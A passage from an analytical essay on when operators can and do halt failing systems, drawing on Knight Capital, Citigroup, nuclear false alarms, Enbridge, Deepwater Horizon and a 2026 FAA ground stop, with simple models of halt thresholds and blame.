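A rollback is safe only if the older version is, so unlike a disconnection, it depends on a guess about the cause. Removing the new code was therefore not the generic mitigation it appeared to be. The team had good reason to suspect the latest change and was right that the deployment had gone wrong. But the fault was on the server that had not received the new code, and the old code had been dangerous since 2005.

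Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that Knight "needed clear guidance for its technology personnel" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such guidance would have removed two limits on intervention by telling staff what level of trading called for a halt and that they were allowed to order one. The employees who raised the alarm wrote to managers, which suggests that they did not think they could stop the router themselves. There is no public account of what the managers discussed, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed disconnecting the router and was refused.

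On the three-part test, more time would not have helped. If the trades had come at half the speed, the loss might have been $230 million, but the staff would still have been looking for the fault and removed the good code. Better information would probably have changed the outcome, either before the open, if someone had read the e-mails, or just after it, if a display had shown the router sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Clearer authority would probably also have been enough. A technician with a standing instruction to disconnect the router when the 33 Account passed its limit would have had grounds to do so in the first minute, if they had known the limit.

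### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and it took full effect a year later. It requires brokers that can trade directly on an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must be designed to block orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must control them itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the SEC described these reports as a supplement to the automatic controls.

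The SEC required pre-trade controls partly because of earlier accidents. Its proposal for the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), describes two that resemble Knight's in different ways. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it went far beyond its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the close. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the resulting trade, so recognizing the mistake a moment later did not help. An automatic check before the orders went out would have suited both cases.

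Knight had some checks of this kind, but not where it needed them. A control in the router kept order prices within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it did not apply to orders, like the 212, that arrived before the open for the opening auction. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies if they passed preset profit-and-loss limits. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, the participants decided that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

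Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Two of the six failings the SEC listed were missing automatic controls. The others concerned Knight's written description of its controls, its handling of new code and of incidents, its reviews and its chief executive's certification. The finding on disconnection is one of these. The rule does not specifically require firms to tell staff when to disconnect a system, but the SEC derived that duty from the general requirement that brokers have procedures to manage the risks of market access. Its remedy therefore addresses both speed and comprehension, with an automatic limit for the first seconds and instructions to staff for the minutes after that.

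### Citigroup's basket of 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London stopped a mistaken order in about 14 minutes. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the most detailed timeline.

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The trader then checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. The price feed behind that field was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the right number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

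At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see the first 18 without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. The only warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader dismissed the soft warnings. A final box then gave the basket's remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

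Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the original basket. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion, the trading system refused another $7 billion, and further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade. The algorithm was also set to spread the sale over the whole day, so much of what remained never reached the market. The slower pace gave people time to intervene, which Knight's staff had not had.

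Two teams were supposed to monitor the trading. The first was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts that arrived within six seconds. When share prices fell, the covering staff called other desks and searched the news for the cause while their own firm was selling. The second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the order had ended.

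The trader found the mistake by accident at 09:07, while checking that a colleague had booked a different trade. A position that should have been about $1 billion in one direction was $800 million in the other, and growing. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, "after several attempts". By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and a leading European index had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close. Citigroup's loss came to $48 million.

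| Stage, and who could act | More time | Better information | Clearer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 8:01–9:30 a.m. (recipients of the e-mails) | No | Probably | No |
| Knight, 9:30 a.m. onwards (senior and technical staff) | No | Probably | Probably |
| Citigroup, before 08:56:40 (trader) | No | Probably | No |
| Citigroup, 08:56:40–09:07 (trader and monitoring desks) | No | Probably | Unlikely |
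| Citigroup, 09:07–09:10:30 (trader) | Only part of the loss | No | No |

Understanding was the main limit at Citigroup. The trader could cancel the order at any moment and did so within three and a half minutes of noticing a problem. The correct total had been on the screen from the start, but too many other figures and warnings surrounded it for it to help. Authority might have mattered for the desk covering for colleagues, which did not normally watch orders from inside the firm. But its staff did not connect the falling market with Citigroup, so they would have had no reason to suspend the order even with a clearer right to do so.

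The last three and a half minutes were a quarter of the order's trading time, so if it sold at an even rate, a cancel command that worked the first time could have avoided up to about $350 million of the sales. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. The firm added it there eleven days after the order.

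## False alarms in nuclear early warning

A trader or a grid operator has to act to stop a runaway system, but the officers who watch for nuclear attack mostly have to avoid acting on false alarms. Their satellites, radars and computers report incoming missiles but cannot launch any, so a false report does its main harm only if people believe it and launch missiles in reply. In several Cold War alarms, people decided within minutes not to act.

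### The minutes left to a leader

The time a leader has to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time others spend detecting the launch, assessing it and conferring. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

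American officers assessed warnings in stages. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference. The posts included NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that analysed the sensor data, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

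Warning time depends on the sensor and on where the missile is launched. The American figures below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Soviet figures come from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

| Threat and sensor | Warning (minutes) |
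|---|---|
| Soviet land-based missile, US satellites | 25–30 |
| Soviet land-based missile, US northern radars | About 15 |
| Soviet submarine missile, US coastal radars of the 1960s | 3–7 |
| US land-based missile, Soviet radars | Up to 15 |
| US land-based missile, Soviet satellites | Perhaps 30 |
| US Pershing II missile in Europe | As little as 8 |

In November 1979 American officers needed six to eight minutes to reject a false alarm. If they had 25 to 30 minutes of satellite warning, that would leave 17 to 24 minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir by the later CIA director Robert Gates. The rest would presumably be needed to reach the president, brief him and get an order to the missile crews before the warheads landed.

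A missile from a nearby submarine could land before the officers had finished conferring. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that one was about to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom (1979), wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom wondered afterwards how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Under the 30-minute rule, a reactor designer would not count on human judgement in any of these cases.

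### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was testing software on its live warning computer because its request for a separate test machine had failed for lack of funds, and a simulated attack appeared on the real displays. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a declassified White House file.

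Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw anomalies in less than a minute, because they received data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 of them on their way. A Pentagon threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded at that point that an attack was under way, which doesn't fit either account.

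Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts conflict about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft did, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but his account is probably the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, in a secret memo that other officials could check.

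### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, as his instructions required for any indication of attack. Over the next 15 minutes, SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

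Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages had caused the error. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously transmitted a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

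The officers disbelieved the report almost at once, but they took about half an hour to end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference after everyone had decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater accepted his explanation that he did this to close the incident. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) and thought their view was too generous. The conference led to further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false.

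Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error returned. SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, although it knew by then that the system was producing false numbers. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officials kept the second alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

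The best-known story about these alarms comes from Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was one minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour and the repeated twos in the missile count fit June, but Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November, so the story may merge two events.

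### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. His job was to validate warnings from a new satellite system and pass them up the chain of command. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, though they call this a guess.

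Petrov had no second sensor to consult at first, because Soviet radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, roughly halfway through the flight. He reasoned that an American attack would be massive and that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the satellites, and that the radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into view. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, which had entered service before it was fully ready. Another officer on that shift might have known less about the system's flaws.

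Petrov's later account is almost the only source for why he disbelieved the alarm. He believed that the investigators who questioned him wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment. It is uncertain whether he prevented a war, because he could not launch anything, several levels of command above him would have assessed the warning, and specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have fired before a nuclear weapon exploded on Soviet soil.

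### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a research rocket launched off the coast of Norway appeared on Russian radar to be the start of an American nuclear attack. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

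There is much less public evidence about this alarm than about the American ones, and no firm figure for how many minutes Yeltsin had left. There were probably fewer than in 1983, because a missile from the Norwegian Sea travels a shorter distance than one from Montana. The radars were tracking a real rocket, so a check for faulty equipment would have found none. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would also have helped less, since an attacker might first launch a single missile to blind the defenders. The Russians could keep tracking the rocket to see whether its path threatened them, but this used up the time they had to respond.

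### Why doubt took so little time

The officers succeeded within minutes partly because their task was narrow. They only had to decide whether a report was believable, while the engineers at Cloudflare and Rogers had to find a fault before they could fix it. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure of November 1979, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again. If the officers had needed to find the cause before rejecting the alarms, they could not have done it in time.

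It helped that the officers could check the report against other sensors, and that they knew false alarms were common and no attack had ever happened. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and 147 on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, and none of the threats was real.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more likely the new evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surprise attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year and that the computers falsely show an attack three times a year. When the display shows an attack, the odds that it is real are 0.01 to 3, or 1 to 300.

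The officer then looks at the sensors directly. Suppose they detect 99 of every 100 real attacks and, by coincidence, seem to show an attack during 1 in 100 false alarms. Seeing nothing is then 99 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so the odds of an attack fall to 1 in 29,700. If the officer sees launches, the odds rise by a factor of 99 instead. In the second row of the table, an attack is 50 times as likely beforehand, as it might be in a severe crisis.

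| Chance that the attack is real | Display alone | Sensors show nothing | Sensors also show launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 0.3% | 0.003% | 25% |
| Severe crisis | 14% | 0.2% | 94% |

An officer in a crisis whose sensors detect no missiles has better grounds for doubting an attack warning than one in a quiet period who has only the warning display. This holds only if the sensors fail independently of the display. They were independent in June 1980, because the satellite and submarine-radar data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty equipment. In 1983 the satellites caused the error, so Petrov had to rely on his expectations until the radars could have detected any missiles.

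This reasoning can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Wright argues that the consequences of such a mistake would be limited, because the United States could still retaliate from submarines. If it had lost every land-based missile in 2015, it would still have had about 1,050 submarine warheads. But planners value an early decision because leaders and command posts might not survive to order retaliation.

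### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced a similar decision and trusted the computer's classification. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen, after the computer classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

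The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They tried to identify the aircraft electronically, but its transponder did not respond. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not easily check the track against other radars. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

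The base rates gave crews reason to doubt an alarm in Iraq as well, since coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties for every missile Iraq fired. But American reviewers found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and a crew that ignored a real missile might die within the minute. Waiting was safe for a NORAD officer with half an hour, but not obviously for these crews. On the three-part test, either more time or better information would probably have saved the Tornado. The crew already had the authority to hold fire.

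### Only the alarms that ended well

All four nuclear alarms ended without a launch, but if one had led to nuclear war, the war would have destroyed much of the evidence and killed many of the people who might have studied it. The good outcomes are therefore only weak evidence that human judgement is reliable. Even if each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of a launch, there would have been about a two in three chance that all four ended without one.

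The record also omits many false alarms that people easily recognized as false. On 28 May 1980, false missiles appeared at two command posts for about six seconds, and nobody called a conference. The public did not learn of this for decades. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent false data two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these errors before June 1980.

How close an alarm came to disaster is better evidence than its outcome. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps first. GAO, the congressional audit office, testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These assessments are compatible if GAO was referring to the alert of the bombers and the senators were referring to a launch.

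Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. In the invented example, tests and a crisis together raise the chance of a real attack from 0.003 per cent to 94 per cent, although the alarm is still false. Soviet missile launches did sometimes complicate an assessment. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to threaten North America. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they had worked out where the missiles would land.

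### What governments promise about human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of these decisions. The United States said in its 2022 nuclear posture review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not a party to either statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

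These commitments differ in how much they cover. The Biden–Xi statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, and people made every decision in June 1980. The fault was in the information they received. Only the word "informing" in the American text covers that. A promise of human control can also leave people with little to judge. The Soviet Union developed its Perimeter system in the 1980s. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could start a semi-automatic strike, with only a few officers in a bunker to send the order.

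Podvig argues that a human in the loop guarantees little, because in 1980 the checklists kept the alarm going after the officers had stopped believing it. He asks what would have happened if the display had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number. A phone call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had produced its assessment.

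## Authority to halt, and why operators hesitate to use it

Unlike the officers who doubted the nuclear alarms, people who run pipelines, drilling rigs or air traffic often have to stop an operation before the evidence is complete, because the damage grows until they do. Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect their router. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers in 2003 but did not.

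Organisations can delegate the authority to halt before a failure occurs. They have to name a person who can order the halt alone and specify which readings or events should trigger it. That person also needs a means of halting that still works during the failure, and protection from blame if the halt proves unnecessary. A bill that requires AI developers to be able to shut a model down covers the means of halting, but not necessarily the other three.

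### The ten-minute rule at Enbridge

The Canadian company Enbridge ran an oil pipeline, Line 6B, from Indiana across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. On 25 July 2010 the line burst near Marshall, Michigan, and staff at Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, did not find out for more than 17 hours. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs the night from alarm records and staff conversations.

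Enbridge already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. In 1991, another of its pipelines burst in Minnesota and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff blamed the alarms on faulty instruments and a gap in the oil, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

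Column separation is a gap that forms in a pipeline where the pressure drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour. It is harmless, and operators usually close it by pumping in more oil. A burst pipe also lowers the pressure, but pumping then makes the spill worse.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | Line 6B bursts in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and alarms appear within seconds |
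| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the leak alarm to column separation |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | Staff restart the line and pump for 59 minutes |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Staff restart it again for 32 minutes |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager agrees to a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close the valves on either side of the rupture |

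During the two restarts, staff pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken line, 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. By July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The mistake was easy to make on the first evening because starting or stopping a line sometimes set off the leak alarm, and this alarm cleared once the oil stopped flowing, as it would after any shutdown. But three of the warning signs on Enbridge's own list had appeared together, which should have led to emergency calls to field staff.

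By morning there was stronger evidence of a leak. At 4:24 a.m., twenty minutes after the restart began, the pressure beyond Marshall was still almost zero. The operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but by 5:00 the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons. Column separation was also a less likely explanation, because it usually happens where a line climbs and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.

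By 4:24 the ten-minute rule called for a shutdown. Instead, a shift lead and an analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after his estimate of the time needed to refill the line. The operator told a colleague in Sarnia that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

### Who was supposed to decide

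The NTSB found that Enbridge's operators had "the final authority to terminate flow without the fear of repercussion". But the analysts judged whether a leak alarm was valid, and everyone else treated their judgement as the decision, although the analysts were instructed to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision to the operator. The on-call supervisor, who could have refused a restart, also deferred to the analyst.

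The analyst called the alarm "false" because the software could not work properly with vapour in the line, and so could not show whether there was a leak. His colleagues took him to mean that there was no leak. The regional manager drew a similar conclusion from the lack of phone calls, but residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since 9:25 p.m. Firefighters had looked for a natural gas leak, found none and left without contacting Enbridge.

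Following the ten-minute rule would have prevented most of the spill. At the average rate of the two restarts, about 7,500 gallons a minute, ten minutes of pumping would have added 75,000 gallons to the 160,000 or so that leaked without any pumping. If the ten minutes were counted from the first leak alarm at 4:12 rather than from the start of pumping, the pumping would have added about 135,000 gallons. The total would have been 235,000 to 295,000 gallons, or 28 to 35 per cent of the actual spill.

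This estimate assumes the line would have stayed shut. The rule required field staff to check for a leak and a supervisor to give permission before a restart. Control room staff got permission for the second restart but sent nobody to check. Authority to halt does little good if colleagues can reverse the halt without new evidence.

Managers had counted on the ten-minute rule to keep any spill small, but an operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding it. Few of them had seen a rupture, but one analyst said that column separation accounted for three of the five calls he received in a typical shift. When pumping past the limit closed the gap in the column, doing it again would have seemed safe.

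### Two people in charge on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged from a well in the Gulf of Mexico onto the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosions and fire killed 11 people. The rig had an emergency disconnect, a sequence that cuts the drill pipe, seals the well and releases the rig from it.

While the rig was attached to the well, its manager was in charge, but the captain could take over in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard report on the accident found that command did not pass to the captain when the explosions began, and that he asked the manager for permission to disconnect. The captain also consulted Daun Winslow, a visiting official who worked for the rig's owner and was outside the chain of command. Winslow testified that the captain told him the rig had no power and asked, "Can we, or should we ... disconnect" (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

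The confusion probably made little difference by then. The Bud's Offshore Energy post *more on the deepwater horizon bop failure* (2011) reports that DNV, which examined the blowout preventer (the stack of valves on top of the well), concluded that the disconnect sequence never started. DNV thought the first explosion had probably cut communication with the valves. The post also raises the possibility that the sequence began and then aborted, because one witness described lights flashing on the control panel.

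An earlier disconnect might not have prevented the explosion. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), the crew had already closed the blowout preventer by hand, but oil and gas above it kept rising to the rig. The explosion probably triggered an automatic system for sealing the well, which also failed. To prevent the explosion, the crew would have had to recognise that gas was entering the well before that gas passed the blowout preventer.

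| Stage, and who could act | More time | Better information | Clearer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge, evening of the rupture (control room) | No | Probably | No |
| Enbridge, the two restarts (operator) | No | Probably | Possibly |
| Deepwater Horizon, before the explosion (drilling crew) | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely |
| Deepwater Horizon, after the explosion (captain and manager) | No | No | Only if the link still worked |

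Enbridge's restarts are marked "possibly" because the operator already suspected a leak and might have stopped sooner if he had understood that the decision was his and not the analyst's.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA regulates aircraft and runs US air traffic control. On Friday 13 November 2026, radio and radar signals began to cut in and out at the centres that direct high-altitude flights. This started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's account in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) gives 3:36, citing Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy.

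At about 3:54 the FAA's Command Center suspended all departures nationwide "until further notice", according to AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems*. It had halted Chicago traffic shortly before. Aircraft already in the air could continue and land. The FAA confirmed in a statement that its technicians were still investigating when it issued the stop.

Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., but Duffy still could not tell reporters that evening why the network had become overloaded (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). He said a technician from the contractor L3Harris had failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. The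 technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line. This set off a flood of messages that spread across the network.

L3Harris emphasizes a different cause, an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's account may change, since WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that he called the analysis preliminary. Duffy later told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

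The FAA halted departures without a diagnosis, 18 to 24 minutes after the trouble began, depending on when that was. It helped that the Command Center manages traffic nationwide and often stops flights to a single airport or region. Head Topics' *FAA National Operations Manager Orders Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ATC Outages*, an unconfirmed account, attributes the order to the centre's National Operations Manager, acting on incomplete data. Ben Sliney had set a precedent by ordering a nationwide stop from the same post on 11 September 2001, his first day in the job.

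Protection from blame came after the stop. Duffy repeatedly refused to apologise for it, and Bedford said, "blame me if we need to blame somebody" (Burg, 2026, *FAA Administrator Takes Blame For Nationwide Ground Stop*). Neither could have influenced the decision on 13 November, but both may reassure the next person who has to make such a decision.

It is harder to say whether the whole country had to stop. Burg reports nearly 20,000 cancellations by the morning of 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the failure affected 17 of 22 centres, although officials first said it affected all of them. A similar router failure in 2009 did not lead to a nationwide stop. The best argument for the nationwide order is that at 3:54 nobody knew which centre would lose its signals next.

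### How sure an operator should be

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much certainty a halt requires. Suppose a halt costs $1 million and prevents a $50 million loss if the trouble is real. If the chance of real trouble is p, waiting costs an average of 50p million dollars, so halting pays when

50p > 1, or p > 0.02

In general, an operator should halt when the probability of real trouble exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the loss it would prevent. If the halt costs less than a twentieth of that loss, she should halt at a 5 per cent chance of trouble, even though 19 out of 20 such halts will be unnecessary.

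The operator may also worry about blame. Suppose her managers blame her equally for a false trip and for a failure she did not stop. If p is the probability that a failure is under way, halting carries a 1 − p chance of blame and waiting carries a p chance, so she minimises her chance of blame by waiting until p reaches 50 per cent.

| Chance of real trouble | Average cost of waiting | Cost of halting | Better for the company | Better for the operator |
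|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $1 million | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $1 million | Halt | Wait |
| 20% | $10 million | $1 million | Halt | Wait |
| 40% | $20 million | $1 million | Halt | Wait |
| 60% | $30 million | $1 million | Halt | Halt |

If F is the blame for a false trip and M the blame for a missed failure, an operator minimises her expected blame by halting only when the probability of failure exceeds F/(F + M). To bring that threshold down to 2 per cent, managers would have to blame her 49 times as much for a miss as for a false trip. In practice they may blame her more for the false trip, because everyone can see who ordered an unnecessary halt, while several people usually share the blame for a missed failure. If managers trace only one miss in five to her, and blame her as much for that miss as for a false trip, she does best to wait until she is 83 per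 cent sure.

In this model, removing all blame for false trips would go too far, because an operator who cared only about blame would then halt at the slightest doubt. Managers also have to accept that most halts will be unnecessary. At the 2 per cent threshold, 49 out of 50 halts are false trips, so a manager who judges operators by how often their halts prove justified will teach them to wait.

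Enbridge's operator should have kept the line shut until somebody had inspected it. Suppose the delay would have cost $1 million, an invented figure, and, if there was a leak, saved half of the $767 million clean-up. Waiting would have saved money on average if the chance of a leak was above 0.26 per cent. The operator saw a leak as one of only two explanations, so the chance was far higher than that. Column separation was the more common cause of alarms, but that did not justify pumping.

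The FAA's decision was closer. If each cancellation cost $10,000, also an invented figure, 20,000 of them would cost $200 million. A collision that killed 300 people would cost about $4 billion, using the Transportation Department's past value of roughly $13.7 million per life. The stop would then be worthwhile if it removed a 5 per cent chance of such a collision. The $200 million overstates the added cost of stopping the whole country, because halting only the affected centres would also have cancelled many flights.

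A short wait can be better than an immediate halt if a check will settle whether the trouble is real. Suppose the check takes ten minutes, and the delay adds $5 million of damage if the trouble is real. If p is the probability that it is real, checking first costs an average of 6p million dollars, counting both the damage and the $1 million halt that follows. That is less than the cost of halting immediately if p is below one in six. This reasoning supports a ten-minute rule only if people use the time to obtain new evidence. Enbridge's staff mostly consulted colleagues who were relying on the same readings.

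### Evidence that people hold back

The MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, tested giving hospital staff a standing right to call for help. It randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to carry on as usual or to introduce a medical emergency team. Ward staff could call the team themselves if a patient met set criteria, such as a dangerously fast pulse, or if they were worried about a patient.

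Staff called emergency teams 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new system and 3.1 times in the others. Among patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care unexpectedly, staff had called the team for only 30 per cent. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 in the hospitals with the new system and 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

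The 30 per cent figure shows that staff often did not use their authority, but not why. Some may not have measured the patient's pulse or noticed that it met the criteria, which would be a failure of understanding. In a survey published in 2006, Daryl Jones and colleagues asked 351 nurses at a Melbourne teaching hospital about their reasons. The hospital's rules let nurses call the team directly, but 72 per cent said they would call the ward doctor first. Only 2 per cent said they held back for fear of criticism of their care, and 10 per cent for fear that others would think the patient was not sick enough.

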